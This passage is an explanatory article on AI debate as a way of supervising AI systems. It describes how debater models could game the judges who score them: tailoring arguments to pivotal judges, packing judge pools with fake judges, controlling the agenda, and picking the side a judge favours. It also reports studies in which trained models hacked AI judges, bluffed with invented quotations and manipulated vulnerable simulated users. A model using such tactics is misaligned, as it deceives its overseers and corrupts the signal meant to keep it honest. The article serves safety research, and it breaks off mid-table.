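# How AI Debaters Could Target Pivotal Judges and Exploit the Rules That Combine Their Verdicts

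## What is AI debate, and how can its verdicts be gamed?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge decides which of them wins, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to get dependable verdicts from a judge who knows less, or reasons less well, than the system being judged.

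AI debate is meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method. In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. Debate gives the judge some help by adding an opponent that benefits from pointing out what the judge would otherwise miss.

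### One debate, step by step

A hospital might have to decide whether younger patients should get priority when intensive-care beds run short. In the simplest version Irving and colleagues describe, a debate on this question runs as follows.

1. Both AI systems receive the question.
2. Each states its answer. Say that one answers yes (answer X) and the other no (answer Y).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debater for X might argue that a bed given to a thirty-year-old saves more years of life. Its opponent might reply that a public hospital owes everyone the same care.
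4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

Usually one model plays both sides and improves by arguing against itself. The debate is only a training device, so once training is over, the system can stop after step 2 and simply answer. Its answers then reflect whatever it learned from the judges' verdicts, and no opponent challenges them.

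AI debate rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues left this claim for experiments to settle. In their example, two debaters recommend a holiday. The first proposes Alaska, and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, because each debater looks for the flaw in the other's last statement until they reach something the judge can check. An opponent needs to find only one inconsistency in a false story, so a liar has to keep all of it consistent.

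This idea has a mathematical analogy in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. The algorithm can settle any problem in the class NP by judging answers directly, because solutions to these problems are quick to check once someone supplies them. Judging perfectly played debates lets it settle everything in PSPACE, which includes all of NP as well as problems such as finding perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

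Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with one-sided advocacy on coding and logic problems. Debate made the weaker AI judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific and technical claims rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Every question in both studies had a known right answer.

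### Why training rewards whatever wins

The reward in step 5 depends on the verdict, so it tracks the truth, or the quality of the case, only as far as the judge does. Random errors by the judge do limited harm, since debaters can learn little from noise. But if the judge errs in a regular way, such as by trusting longer answers, debaters can also earn reward by exploiting that error, and they will tend to learn to do so if it is easier than being right. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's errors and biases instead of by having the better case. They take the term from earlier work by Konstantinos Voudouris and co-authors.

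Irving and colleagues conceded that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. As one remedy, they considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the reward, so two debaters could agree on the same lie and both be rewarded.

Training on approval does produce this behaviour when there is no opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check work a model had produced before and after RLHF. The model got no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and by 18.3% on programming. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against fixed AI judges. In one pairing, the share of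 the model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the best test so far of whether an opponent fixes this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without an opponent, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell, and late in training nearly all its solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and then held steady.

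That gain depended on a cap on the critic's words. In early runs without the cap, the critic learned to write at length, which the judge favoured, and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players. Human judges make predictable errors too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) rewrote one side of AI debates to exploit known biases, and verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side.

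### What changes on a contested question

Kenton and colleagues could catch the hacking because they used mathematics problems with known answers. They kept those answers out of training and used them to measure how well the judge's verdicts still tracked correctness. Nobody can do that for the hospital question, because it is a contested question, meaning a question of value, strategy or judgment with no agreed way to check the answer. If the debater for X wins nine debates in ten, it may have the better case, or it may have found something that judges fall for, and its record would look the same either way. Kenton and colleagues name value judgments among the tasks that most need debate, but warn that their results may not carry over to such tasks, because without an objective anchor a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

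The claim about lying also applies to less of the hospital question. Parts of the question are factual, such as how survival in intensive care varies with age, and an opponent can still expose a debater who lies about those. But "years of life matter more than equal treatment" is not a lie, and no fact like the passport can settle it. Irving and colleagues allowed that a reader could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions. In the accompanying OpenAI announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), they asked for tests on value-laden questions and admitted that human judges might believe whatever they want to believe.

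Judges also differ for lasting reasons. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expected disagreement between people and between cultures to survive even at "reflective equilibrium", the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no bias. They advise that an AI system recognise such disagreement and either choose an action that is reasonable on any of the views or leave the matter to further human deliberation. This is sensible when waiting is safe, but hospital staff short of beds cannot wait, and training needs a score from every debate.

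So someone has to combine the verdicts, and when judges disagree about values, whoever picks the method partly decides in advance whose view prevails. If one judge cares most about years of life and another about equal treatment, neither is necessarily making a mistake that pooling their verdicts could cancel. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK government's AI Security Institute treats pooling as a way to cancel mistakes. It asks how best to pool several human raters, on the common assumption that the work they rate has a quality that is knowable in principle, which fails in cases like this one.

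### Three designs and a panel of five

The aggregation rule, or method, turns several judges' verdicts into one result. The judge pool is everyone who may be asked to judge, and the panel is the group that judges one debate. Carro and colleagues observe that earlier debate experiments used one judge per debate, although Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better.

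In a single-judge design, one person hears the hospital debate and decides the verdict. In a majority design, a panel hears it and the answer with more than half the votes wins. In a bridging design, an answer wins only with support from groups that usually disagree. The debate's designers might use judges' past verdicts to sort them into those who tend to favour the greatest total benefit and those who tend to favour equal treatment, then require a majority in each group. Often neither answer will win both majorities, so the designers also need a rule for deadlock, such as calling a fresh panel or returning to existing policy.

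An invented example illustrates the differences. Five judges, A to E, hear an evenly matched debate on the hospital question. Each independently votes for X (priority for younger patients) with the probability shown.

| Judge | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of voting for X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The panel as a whole favors neither side. X wins half the time whether one judge drawn at random decides or a majority of the five does.

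The median judge is the one in the middle when the panel is ordered by how strongly each judge leans towards one answer. Here that is C. A swing judge is one whose verdict could easily go either way. C is the clearest example, while B and D are weaker ones because they vote against their own lean three times in ten. These roles can fall to different judges. On a panel whose probabilities of choosing X are 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.1, the median judge is the one at 0.85 and the swing judge is the one at 0.5.

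A pivotal judge is one whose verdict changes the result, given how the others vote. On a five-member majority panel, a judge is pivotal exactly when the other four split two against two. If A and B vote for X while D and E vote for Y, C is pivotal. If C then votes for X, the count is three to two, and A and B are also pivotal because either could have reversed the result by voting for Y, but D and E are not. When the count is four to one or five to nil, nobody is pivotal. A judge who sits alone is always pivotal. A debater can't know who will be pivotal before the votes are cast, but it can make a good guess, and a natural one is a judge whose views fall near the middle of the panel.

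All this assumes that the winner gets the full reward. Kenton and colleagues instead sampled their AI judge eight times per debate and scored each side by its share of the votes, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75. Under this rule, every vote adds the same amount to a side's score, so no judge is pivotal. A debater would then do best to target whichever judge is easiest to sway.

### Three routes of attack

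A debater can try to influence the judges themselves, most simply by tailoring, which means fitting an argument to what it knows or guesses about a particular judge. If C once worked as a nurse, the debater arguing for X might emphasize what nurses see. On a panel, the debater must also choose which judges to tailor for. If all five judges read the same transcript, an argument meant for C may put off B. If the protocol lets judges question the debaters separately, a debater can give each judge a different argument in private.

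A debater can also try to influence which judges decide the debate. If the hospital debate goes to a single judge, X has a 90% chance of winning before A and a 10% chance before E, a bigger difference than most arguments could make. A debater might gain by getting an unfavourable judge removed or, where anyone may join the pool, by filling the pool with fake judges it controls (a Sybil attack).

The remaining target is the rule that turns the judges' votes into a result. A debater can game it without changing the judges' opinions. It might influence which options go to a vote, in what order and with what wording (agenda control), or exploit how a pooling formula treats extreme reports.

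These routes are not equally open. Debaters can try to influence the judges' minds in every debate. The simplest protocol gives them no say over who judges, so they can influence that choice only if the designers have left an opening, such as a right to challenge judges or a pool without identity checks. The rule is partly open to exploitation from step 2 onwards, because the debaters choose the answers. Instead of a flat no, the opponent of X could answer "only to break ties between patients with equal chances of survival", which is nearer to what C would accept. This might be a good-faith compromise or a tactic to win C's vote, and the transcript alone would not show which. In the language-model experiments described so far, the researchers picked the judges and fixed the rule, so the results bear only on influencing the judges' minds.

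### Plans and habits

A debater could do all of this without planning to. A deliberate strategist would work out, say, that C is the likely swing judge and shape its case accordingly, but a system could also argue that way out of habit, because that way of arguing won more often and training reinforced it. Irving and Askell made the general point early on that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

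Kenton and colleagues saw a habit of this sort form despite instructions against it. They told their critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and instead nitpicked the wording of problems, just as it did when told to attack. When they told the solver to mislead the judge, it went back to solving problems correctly during training, probably because that was the easier way to win. Since reward outweighed instructions in both cases, telling debaters to argue fairly about hospital beds will protect the verdict only if fair argument also wins.

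Training can even teach a model to single people out. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes chatbots trained on approval from simulated users, with no debate involved. When only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

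The result in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. The experiment used 145 moral and opinion questions with no answer key. Each model was told about a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own stance, then chose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, though they had not been trained for debate. They may have made this choice on the spot from information about the judge, or they may equally have been following a leftover habit of agreeableness. The experiment does not separate the two.

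The difference matters for defence. A habit can only form around something that recurs over many debates, such as a shared weakness for long answers or a recognisable type of judge. Exploiting a one-off flaw in how a panel is drawn would probably take something closer to planning. Detection differs as well. Wen and colleagues tried probing, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probing can detect misleading behaviour that researchers have planted on purpose, but it did not work on the unintended kind that ordinary training had produced.

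## How far can a debater move a judge by tailoring its arguments?

A debater can sway a single judge in two ways. It can use methods that persuade people in general, such as supplying more facts or sounding more expert, or it can tailor its case to what it knows about that judge. The distinction matters for defence because a limit on length would reduce the number of facts a debater can supply but would not stop it from appealing to judge C's past work as a nurse.

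### Moving a verdict by style alone

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of style on human judges. They had language models debate four detective stories with known culprits over six turns each, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's later turns to exploit one of four biases. Some rewrites leaned on information the judge had seen early (anchoring), while others added length, used technical or legal-sounding jargon, or relied on fallacies such as the false dilemma. Each of 369 people read one debate, either rewritten or plain, and said who was guilty, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

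The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the manipulated debates and the innocent suspect in the other half, so the 8.6-point shift measures the effect of the tricks rather than the advantage of arguing for the truth. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' model, the shift is half the difference between a side's chance of winning when it uses the tricks and its chance when its opponent uses them, so the full difference is about 17 points. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant, since each rests on a small share of the judges, so the data can't show which trick works best.

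The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, which raises the estimate by filtering out ineffective tricks. But the debaters got their tricks from instructions rather than from training against human verdicts, and they knew nothing about the reader. A debater with that training or knowledge might do better.

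Suppose a push of this size acts on log-odds, the scale on which the model of Liu and colleagues adds up influences. In the hospital debate, it would move judge C from an undecided 50% to about 59% for X, judge A from 90% to about 93%, and judge E from 10% to about 14%. Tricks this strong matter for an undecided judge but would rarely change a committed judge's verdict.

Speaking order may matter as much as style. In the same experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each order used a different pair of stories, which may explain part of the gap. In a 2025 experiment on moral and opinion questions, Carro and colleagues found the opposite bias in an AI judge. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models, presumably because nobody could reply to the last speech.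 Designers can cancel an order effect by running each debate in both orders, but they have no such simple fix for style.

### What does it add to know the judge?

To separate the effect of knowledge about the listener from that of general persuasive skill, an experimenter has to vary each while holding the other fixed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their study, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

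They tried three ways of personalising. In the simplest, the model saw the person's starting rating and the person's own explanation of it. In another, they fine-tuned models on past conversations labelled with those answers and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. In the last, a separate scoring model used all of this information to pick the most promising of several draft replies. Averaged over the three, personalising added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the studies added more than one point. Other changes to the persuader were worth far more:

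| Change to the persuader | Extra movement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the person | 0.43 |
| Training it with ten times the computing power (projected) | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing its replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Letting GPT-4o converse instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 |
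| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

So arguing well helps a debater much more than tailoring does. Telling the model to use facts added about five times as much persuasion as giving it personal information, and the difference between two versions of GPT-4o was about eight times as large as the gain from personal information. Even moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

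Much of arguing well seems to consist of making many claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters they had coached on its methods. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely.

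Accuracy mattered little in these studies. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt it had lied (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 work, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, so a debater with plenty of true claims to make would presumably be as persuasive.

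In most of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. Of the 14 listener traits the researchers examined, only the person's starting opinion and prior knowledge of the issue reliably changed the AI's lead. If most traits make so little difference, a profile of the listener is of little use to a persuader.

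*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), however, cites earlier research in which language models were especially persuasive in one-to-one conversation once they knew a person's background and beliefs. The 0.43-point estimate is still the better one for a single political conversation with a stranger, because it comes from the 2025 experiments, which are far larger than most work on the question and compare personalisation directly with its alternatives.

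It is less clear whether this estimate applies to AI debate. The persuaders in these experiments had no opponent. Two debaters with equal word limits can make roughly equal numbers of claims, so any advantage from sheer volume should largely cancel, and what one debater knows about the judge would account for more of the remaining difference. The experiments also gave the models only a short questionnaire about someone they would meet once, whereas a judge who hears hundreds of debates leaves a record of verdicts from which a debater could learn much more. Finally, because a verdict is a yes or a no, an average shift of half a point in opinion matters little for most people but a great deal for someone who is nearly undecided.

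Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading doesn't protect a debate judge either, because the judge votes right after the last speech, when the effect is strongest, and the winner gets its reward then.

### Picking the side that suits the judge

A debater that knows the judge can also pick the answer it defends to suit that judge, as the models in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues tended to do.

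The researchers first established each model's own stance. They asked four models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions five times each, rephrased the questions, and discarded the roughly half on which any model gave inconsistent answers. They then asked each model to choose a side, sometimes with a description of a judge who leaned the other way. The models rarely departed from their earlier stance without the description, but did so far more often with it (p < 0.0001). The two GPT models switched more in debates, while Claude and Gemini switched more when they were to argue alone.

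Carro and colleagues leave open whether switching stances helped the models win. Their experiment could not have settled it, because they told the judge (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to stay objective, so it never played the character in the description. Their results suggest that switching did not help, since all four models won more often when defending their original stance. This may mean that models argue better for what they "believe", as the researchers think, or that the judge, itself a language model, happened to share many of the debaters' opinions. Argument quality does not explain the result, at least as rated by another model, GPT-5, which found the arguments that went against a model's own stance clearer, more relevant and better supported.

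Across repeated debates on the same question, with different models arguing each side, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible figure. Most verdicts therefore depended more on the question and the judge's leanings than on anything the debaters said. If human judges behave similarly on contested questions, a debater free to choose its side can gain more from that choice than from how it argues. With judge E, who favours X only one time in ten, defending Y helps more than any of the rhetorical techniques above.

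This disadvantages the opponent, who has to defend X, but it is a worse problem for people who want to use the trained system, which answers without an opponent. The system may have learned to flatter the judge by giving answers that match the judge's known opinions.

### What training teaches a debater about its judge

In the political experiments, personal information meant a profile. A debater in training needs no description of its judge, because one fixed judge scores it many thousands of times and it can learn from those scores what persuades that judge.

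In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver trained without an opponent was writing remarks in the voice of the judge or critic in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Nobody was training the judge, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the solver learned to write solutions that the judge would approve with little scrutiny.

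Kenton and colleagues also found that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver's ability to win over the judge carried over rather well, while its mathematics carried over poorly. They explain that each mathematical problem needs its own solution, but a judge's weak spot is much the same whatever the problem. This suggests that a debater could learn a judge's weaknesses on questions with known answers and then use them in the hospital debate, where nobody could tell that it was doing so.

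Adding a critic raised peak accuracy by about two points, which recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training with the weak judge instead of the answer key. Kenton and colleagues report that even under a word limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In a further test, they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

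Another group, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, trained debaters on easier mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge was hacked more as training went on. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the task. The other group's model could already do most of the problems, so the group had to restrict its reasoning, whereas their own model still had mathematics to learn. If that is right, debaters turn to exploiting the judge when they have little left to gain from better answers. Contested questions may be like that from the start, because once the relevant facts are known, there may be no better answer to find, only one the judge likes more.

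All of this evidence concerns AI judges. No experiment described here trained debaters against human judges, who tire, differ from one another and cannot vote many thousands of times. Debaters would find it harder to learn from human judges' errors, but human judges would still share some errors, as the detective stories showed.

### Can the opponent expose the trick?

Defenders of debate can reply that the other side has every reason to point out a trick. The detective-story result does not test this reply, even though people fell for the tricks with an opponent present. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the plain version of the case. The experiment is still useful because it measures how much a trick helps when nobody responds to it.

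Rahman and colleagues come closer to testing this. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge claims about the disease that experts had already checked. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds. In the rest, a single copy argued for one verdict, which was wrong about half the time. Judges could question the AI in both formats.

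| Judges | Two debaters, accuracy before and after | One adviser, accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Final accuracy was higher with debate than with a single adviser, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' difference was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser made them less accurate. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser and 8.6% with two debaters. When the adviser argued against a mainstream judge who had started out right, the judge gave up the correct answer about 60% of the time.

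This is good evidence that an opponent protects people from being talked out of the truth. It is weaker evidence about tailoring, because these debaters knew nothing about the human judges and had no training in persuasion. They mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to emotion. Rahman and colleagues did test tailoring on AI judges told to play people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. Accuracy after debate was 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they did not. The profile did not help a false case win, but both debaters had it, so their tailoring may have cancelled out. The AI judges were also imperfect substitutes for the participants, matching their verdicts only about two-thirds of the time.

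Whether an opponent helps also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved the AI judge's accuracy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking when a critic was present, summarising its objection as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because pointing out a trick does not ensure that the judge will check for it.

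Pointing out the truth isn't the easiest way to win, either. Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the answer key. A critic rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for moving the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway for the critic to learn from.

A right of reply may help against a dishonest critic. When Kenton and colleagues let the solver answer the critic, the weakened judge's accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved without the reply. The solver, like the critic, began using capitals and accusations. But Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. Their debaters had no debate training, so there were probably fewer bluffs to rebut.

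Human judges who notice manipulation seem to resist it. Liu and colleagues asked people after the verdict which side had used a biased style. The 30% who answered correctly had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. The cause could run the other way, since someone who has already rejected a case will find it easier to call it manipulative. Even if noticing did help, 70% of the judges did not identify the biased side, and there was no opponent to point it out. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, which suggests that an opponent would do better to direct the judge to something checkable than to complain about style.

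On a contested question, debaters have less checkable evidence to show the judge. If the debater for X dwells on what nurses see because C was a nurse, everything it says may be true and relevant. The opponent can object that this is an appeal to C's past, but C may reasonably answer that nurses' experience is relevant to a question about hospital beds. The opponent would do better to tailor its own arguments too, for example by reminding C how nurses feel about turning a patient away because of age. That restores some balance, provided the opponent knows as much about C as its rival does and can see what its rival has said. If the protocol lets each debater speak to C in private, the opponent can't see its rival's arguments or answer them.

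## Why would a debater aim at one judge on a majority panel?

A debater can rarely tailor its case to every judge on a panel. Length limits force it to choose whose concerns to address, and some judges will vote for or against it almost regardless of what it says. It gains the most by addressing a judge who can still be persuaded and whose vote is likely to decide the debate.

### Working through the panel of five

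Judges A to E vote for X with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and each is pivotal when the other four split two against two. The most likely such split for C has A and B voting for X and D and E voting for Y, with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.397. The five other even splits add another 0.116, so C is pivotal about 51% of the time. The same calculation gives about 46% for B and D, and 40% for A and E.

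Suppose the debater for X has one argument that raises a single judge's log-odds by 1 and doesn't affect the others. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so C's probability of voting for X rises from 50% to 73%. The argument changes the result only if it changes that judge's vote and the other four are tied. It therefore raises X's chance of winning by the increase in the judge's probability multiplied by the chance that the judge is pivotal. For C that is 0.23 × 0.51, or about 12 percentage points.

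| Judge who hears the argument | Chance of voting for X, before and after | Chance of being pivotal | X's chance of winning (50% without the argument) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% → 96% | 40% | 52% |
| B | 70% → 86% | 46% | 57% |
| C | 50% → 73% | 51% | 62% |
| D | 30% → 54% | 46% | 61% |
| E | 10% → 23% | 40% | 55% |

C is a much better target than A, mainly because the argument moves C's vote by 23 points and A's by only 6. The two judges differ less in their chance of being pivotal.

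For the debater for X, D is almost as good a target as C and a better one than B. B and D are equally likely to be pivotal, but B already leans towards X and has less room to move. For the same reason, the debater for Y would work on C first and then on B. Each side gains more from persuading judges who lean slightly against it than judges who lean slightly towards it.

If C sat alone, the same argument would give X a 73% chance of winning. The panel roughly halves what a debater gains by persuading C, because C's vote decides the outcome only about half the time. This push is also large, about three times the effect of the style tricks that Liu and colleagues tested. A push as small as theirs, if it reached only C, would raise X's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

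The two debaters may want different targets when the median judge is not the swing judge. Suppose five judges have probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.1 of voting for X. The median judge (0.85) is pivotal about 46% of the time and the swing judge (0.5) only 23%. The debater for X raises its chance of winning by about 5 points by working on the swing judge and 4 by working on the median, who is already likely to vote for X. The debater for Y, who probably starts with a majority against it, gains 8 points from the median and 5 from the swing judge.

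### When everyone hears the same argument

These figures assume that an argument affects only the judge it targets. That is plausible if the debater can speak to C in private. In a public debate, whatever the debater says to C also reaches the other four judges.

When every judge hears an argument aimed at one of them, its effect on the others can help or hurt the debater. If it raises all five judges' log-odds by 1, X's chance of winning on the first panel rises from 50% to 83%, well above the 73% it would reach if C were the only judge, because a majority vote magnifies a shift shared by all the judges. But if the appeal to C's past as a nurse raises C's log-odds by 1 and irritates B enough to lower B's by 1, X's chance is about 49%, slightly worse than without the appeal. Tailoring an argument to one judge is therefore riskier in public than in private, and public argument favors whatever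 persuades judges in general.

### The median voter theorem

The advice to aim at the middle judge is supported by the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. A simple form of the theorem fits a debate in which an odd number of judges choose between two answers by majority. Suppose the judges can be ordered from most to least ready to accept answer X, and each votes for the answer they prefer. Then the majority always chooses the answer the median judge prefers. If the median judge prefers X, so does everyone readier to accept it, and together they make a majority.

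The theorem needs all of those conditions. With three or more answers, there may be none that a majority prefers to every other, and whoever sets the order of voting gains power. With more than one dimension, it may be impossible to place the judges on a single line. A hospital judge could favour younger patients because they have more years to live and still object to any rule that makes a doctor check a birth date. The judge in the middle on one of these considerations may be at the edge on the other, so a debater may be able to change who the median judge is by changing what the debate is about.

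The theorem also assumes fixed preferences, whereas each judge on the invented panel has only a probability of voting for each side. That panel's verdict matches C's vote about 76% of the time. It would match every time if A and B were certain to vote for X, and D and E were certain to vote for Y. The theorem describes that limiting case, and real panels come closer to it the more firmly the other judges have made up their minds.

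### What a lone persuader can do to a committee

Economists have studied how to persuade a committee that votes, mostly in models with a single persuader who wants a yes regardless of the facts. The persuader chooses what study to run and may bias its design, but the voters know the design, see the actual result, and update their beliefs correctly. These models show how much a persuader could gain in principle against voters who reason better than most people do, but they aren't evidence about AI systems.

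Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, consider voters who would all agree if they knew the facts but who need different amounts of evidence, such as members of a department voting on whether to hire a candidate. If the evidence is public, the persuader should aim at the median voter, because anything that convinces the median voter also convinces everyone who is easier to persuade. Those easier voters end up more convinced than necessary, which is a waste for the persuader.

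When voters' interests conflict, a single public message can do more than win over the voters in the middle. It can pass a proposal that leaves every voter worse off on average. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example in which a proposal would benefit one of three voters by 1.1 and harm each of the others by 1. Nobody knows who would benefit, and all three are equally likely to, so each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If the truth came out, the two losers would vote the proposal down. But a politician can commission a study that identifies one of the losers and reveals nothing else. Each of the other two then has an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so each expects to gain 0.05 and votes yes. The proposal always passes two to one, so before the study each voter expects to lose 0.3, compared with nothing if the politician had stayed silent.

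This example has no fixed median voter. The majority is made up of whichever two voters the study leaves in doubt. The study also contains nothing false, so an opponent who looked only for lies would find nothing to object to.

Alonso and Câmara prove that, under simple majority, a persuader of this kind always leaves a majority of voters no better off than if they had voted without the study, and sometimes worse off. This can happen even when all the voters would agree if they knew the facts. Under a unanimity rule, the persuader cannot make anyone worse off, because each voter can block the proposal.

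### What private messages add

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives an example in which a government wants a three-member committee to approve a ban on cars on certain days, which takes two votes. Each member thinks there is a 30% chance that the ban would do good, and will vote for it if their estimate rises to at least 50%.

If the government reveals the truth, the ban passes 30% of the time. The government can raise this to 60% with a biased public study that always recommends the ban when it is good and recommends it three times in seven when it is bad. A recommendation is then right half the time, which is just enough to persuade the members. If the government instead sends each member the result of a separate study with the same bias, the ban passes 58% of the time, because the members sometimes get different results and too few vote for it.

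Private messages help the government when it coordinates them. If the ban is bad, the government can, nine times in fourteen, recommend it to exactly two of the three members, chosen at random. Each member still hears a misleading recommendation only three times in seven, so each still believes it. But the government no longer sends a misleading message to a third member whose vote it doesn't need, and the ban passes 75% of the time. Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for voters who need different amounts of evidence. With private messages, the persuader also wins over some of the voters who are harder to convince, and each voter belongs to several possible majorities without knowing which one has formed.

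A persuader who can coordinate private messages should assemble a bare majority whose members change from case to case, rather than focus on one judge.

This plan has a weakness, since a bad ban passes only by two votes to one while a good one passes unanimously. A member who realised that a single vote therefore matters only when the ban is bad would vote no. Kerman and colleagues show that against such members the persuader's best plan is to win one more vote than it needs, so that no member is ever pivotal or has a reason to second-guess the message. Their formulas give how much the persuader loses by securing the extra vote for a panel the size of the one in the hospital debate, with five members, three votes needed and a starting belief of one in three that the proposal is good.

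| What the persuader does | Chance that the proposal passes |
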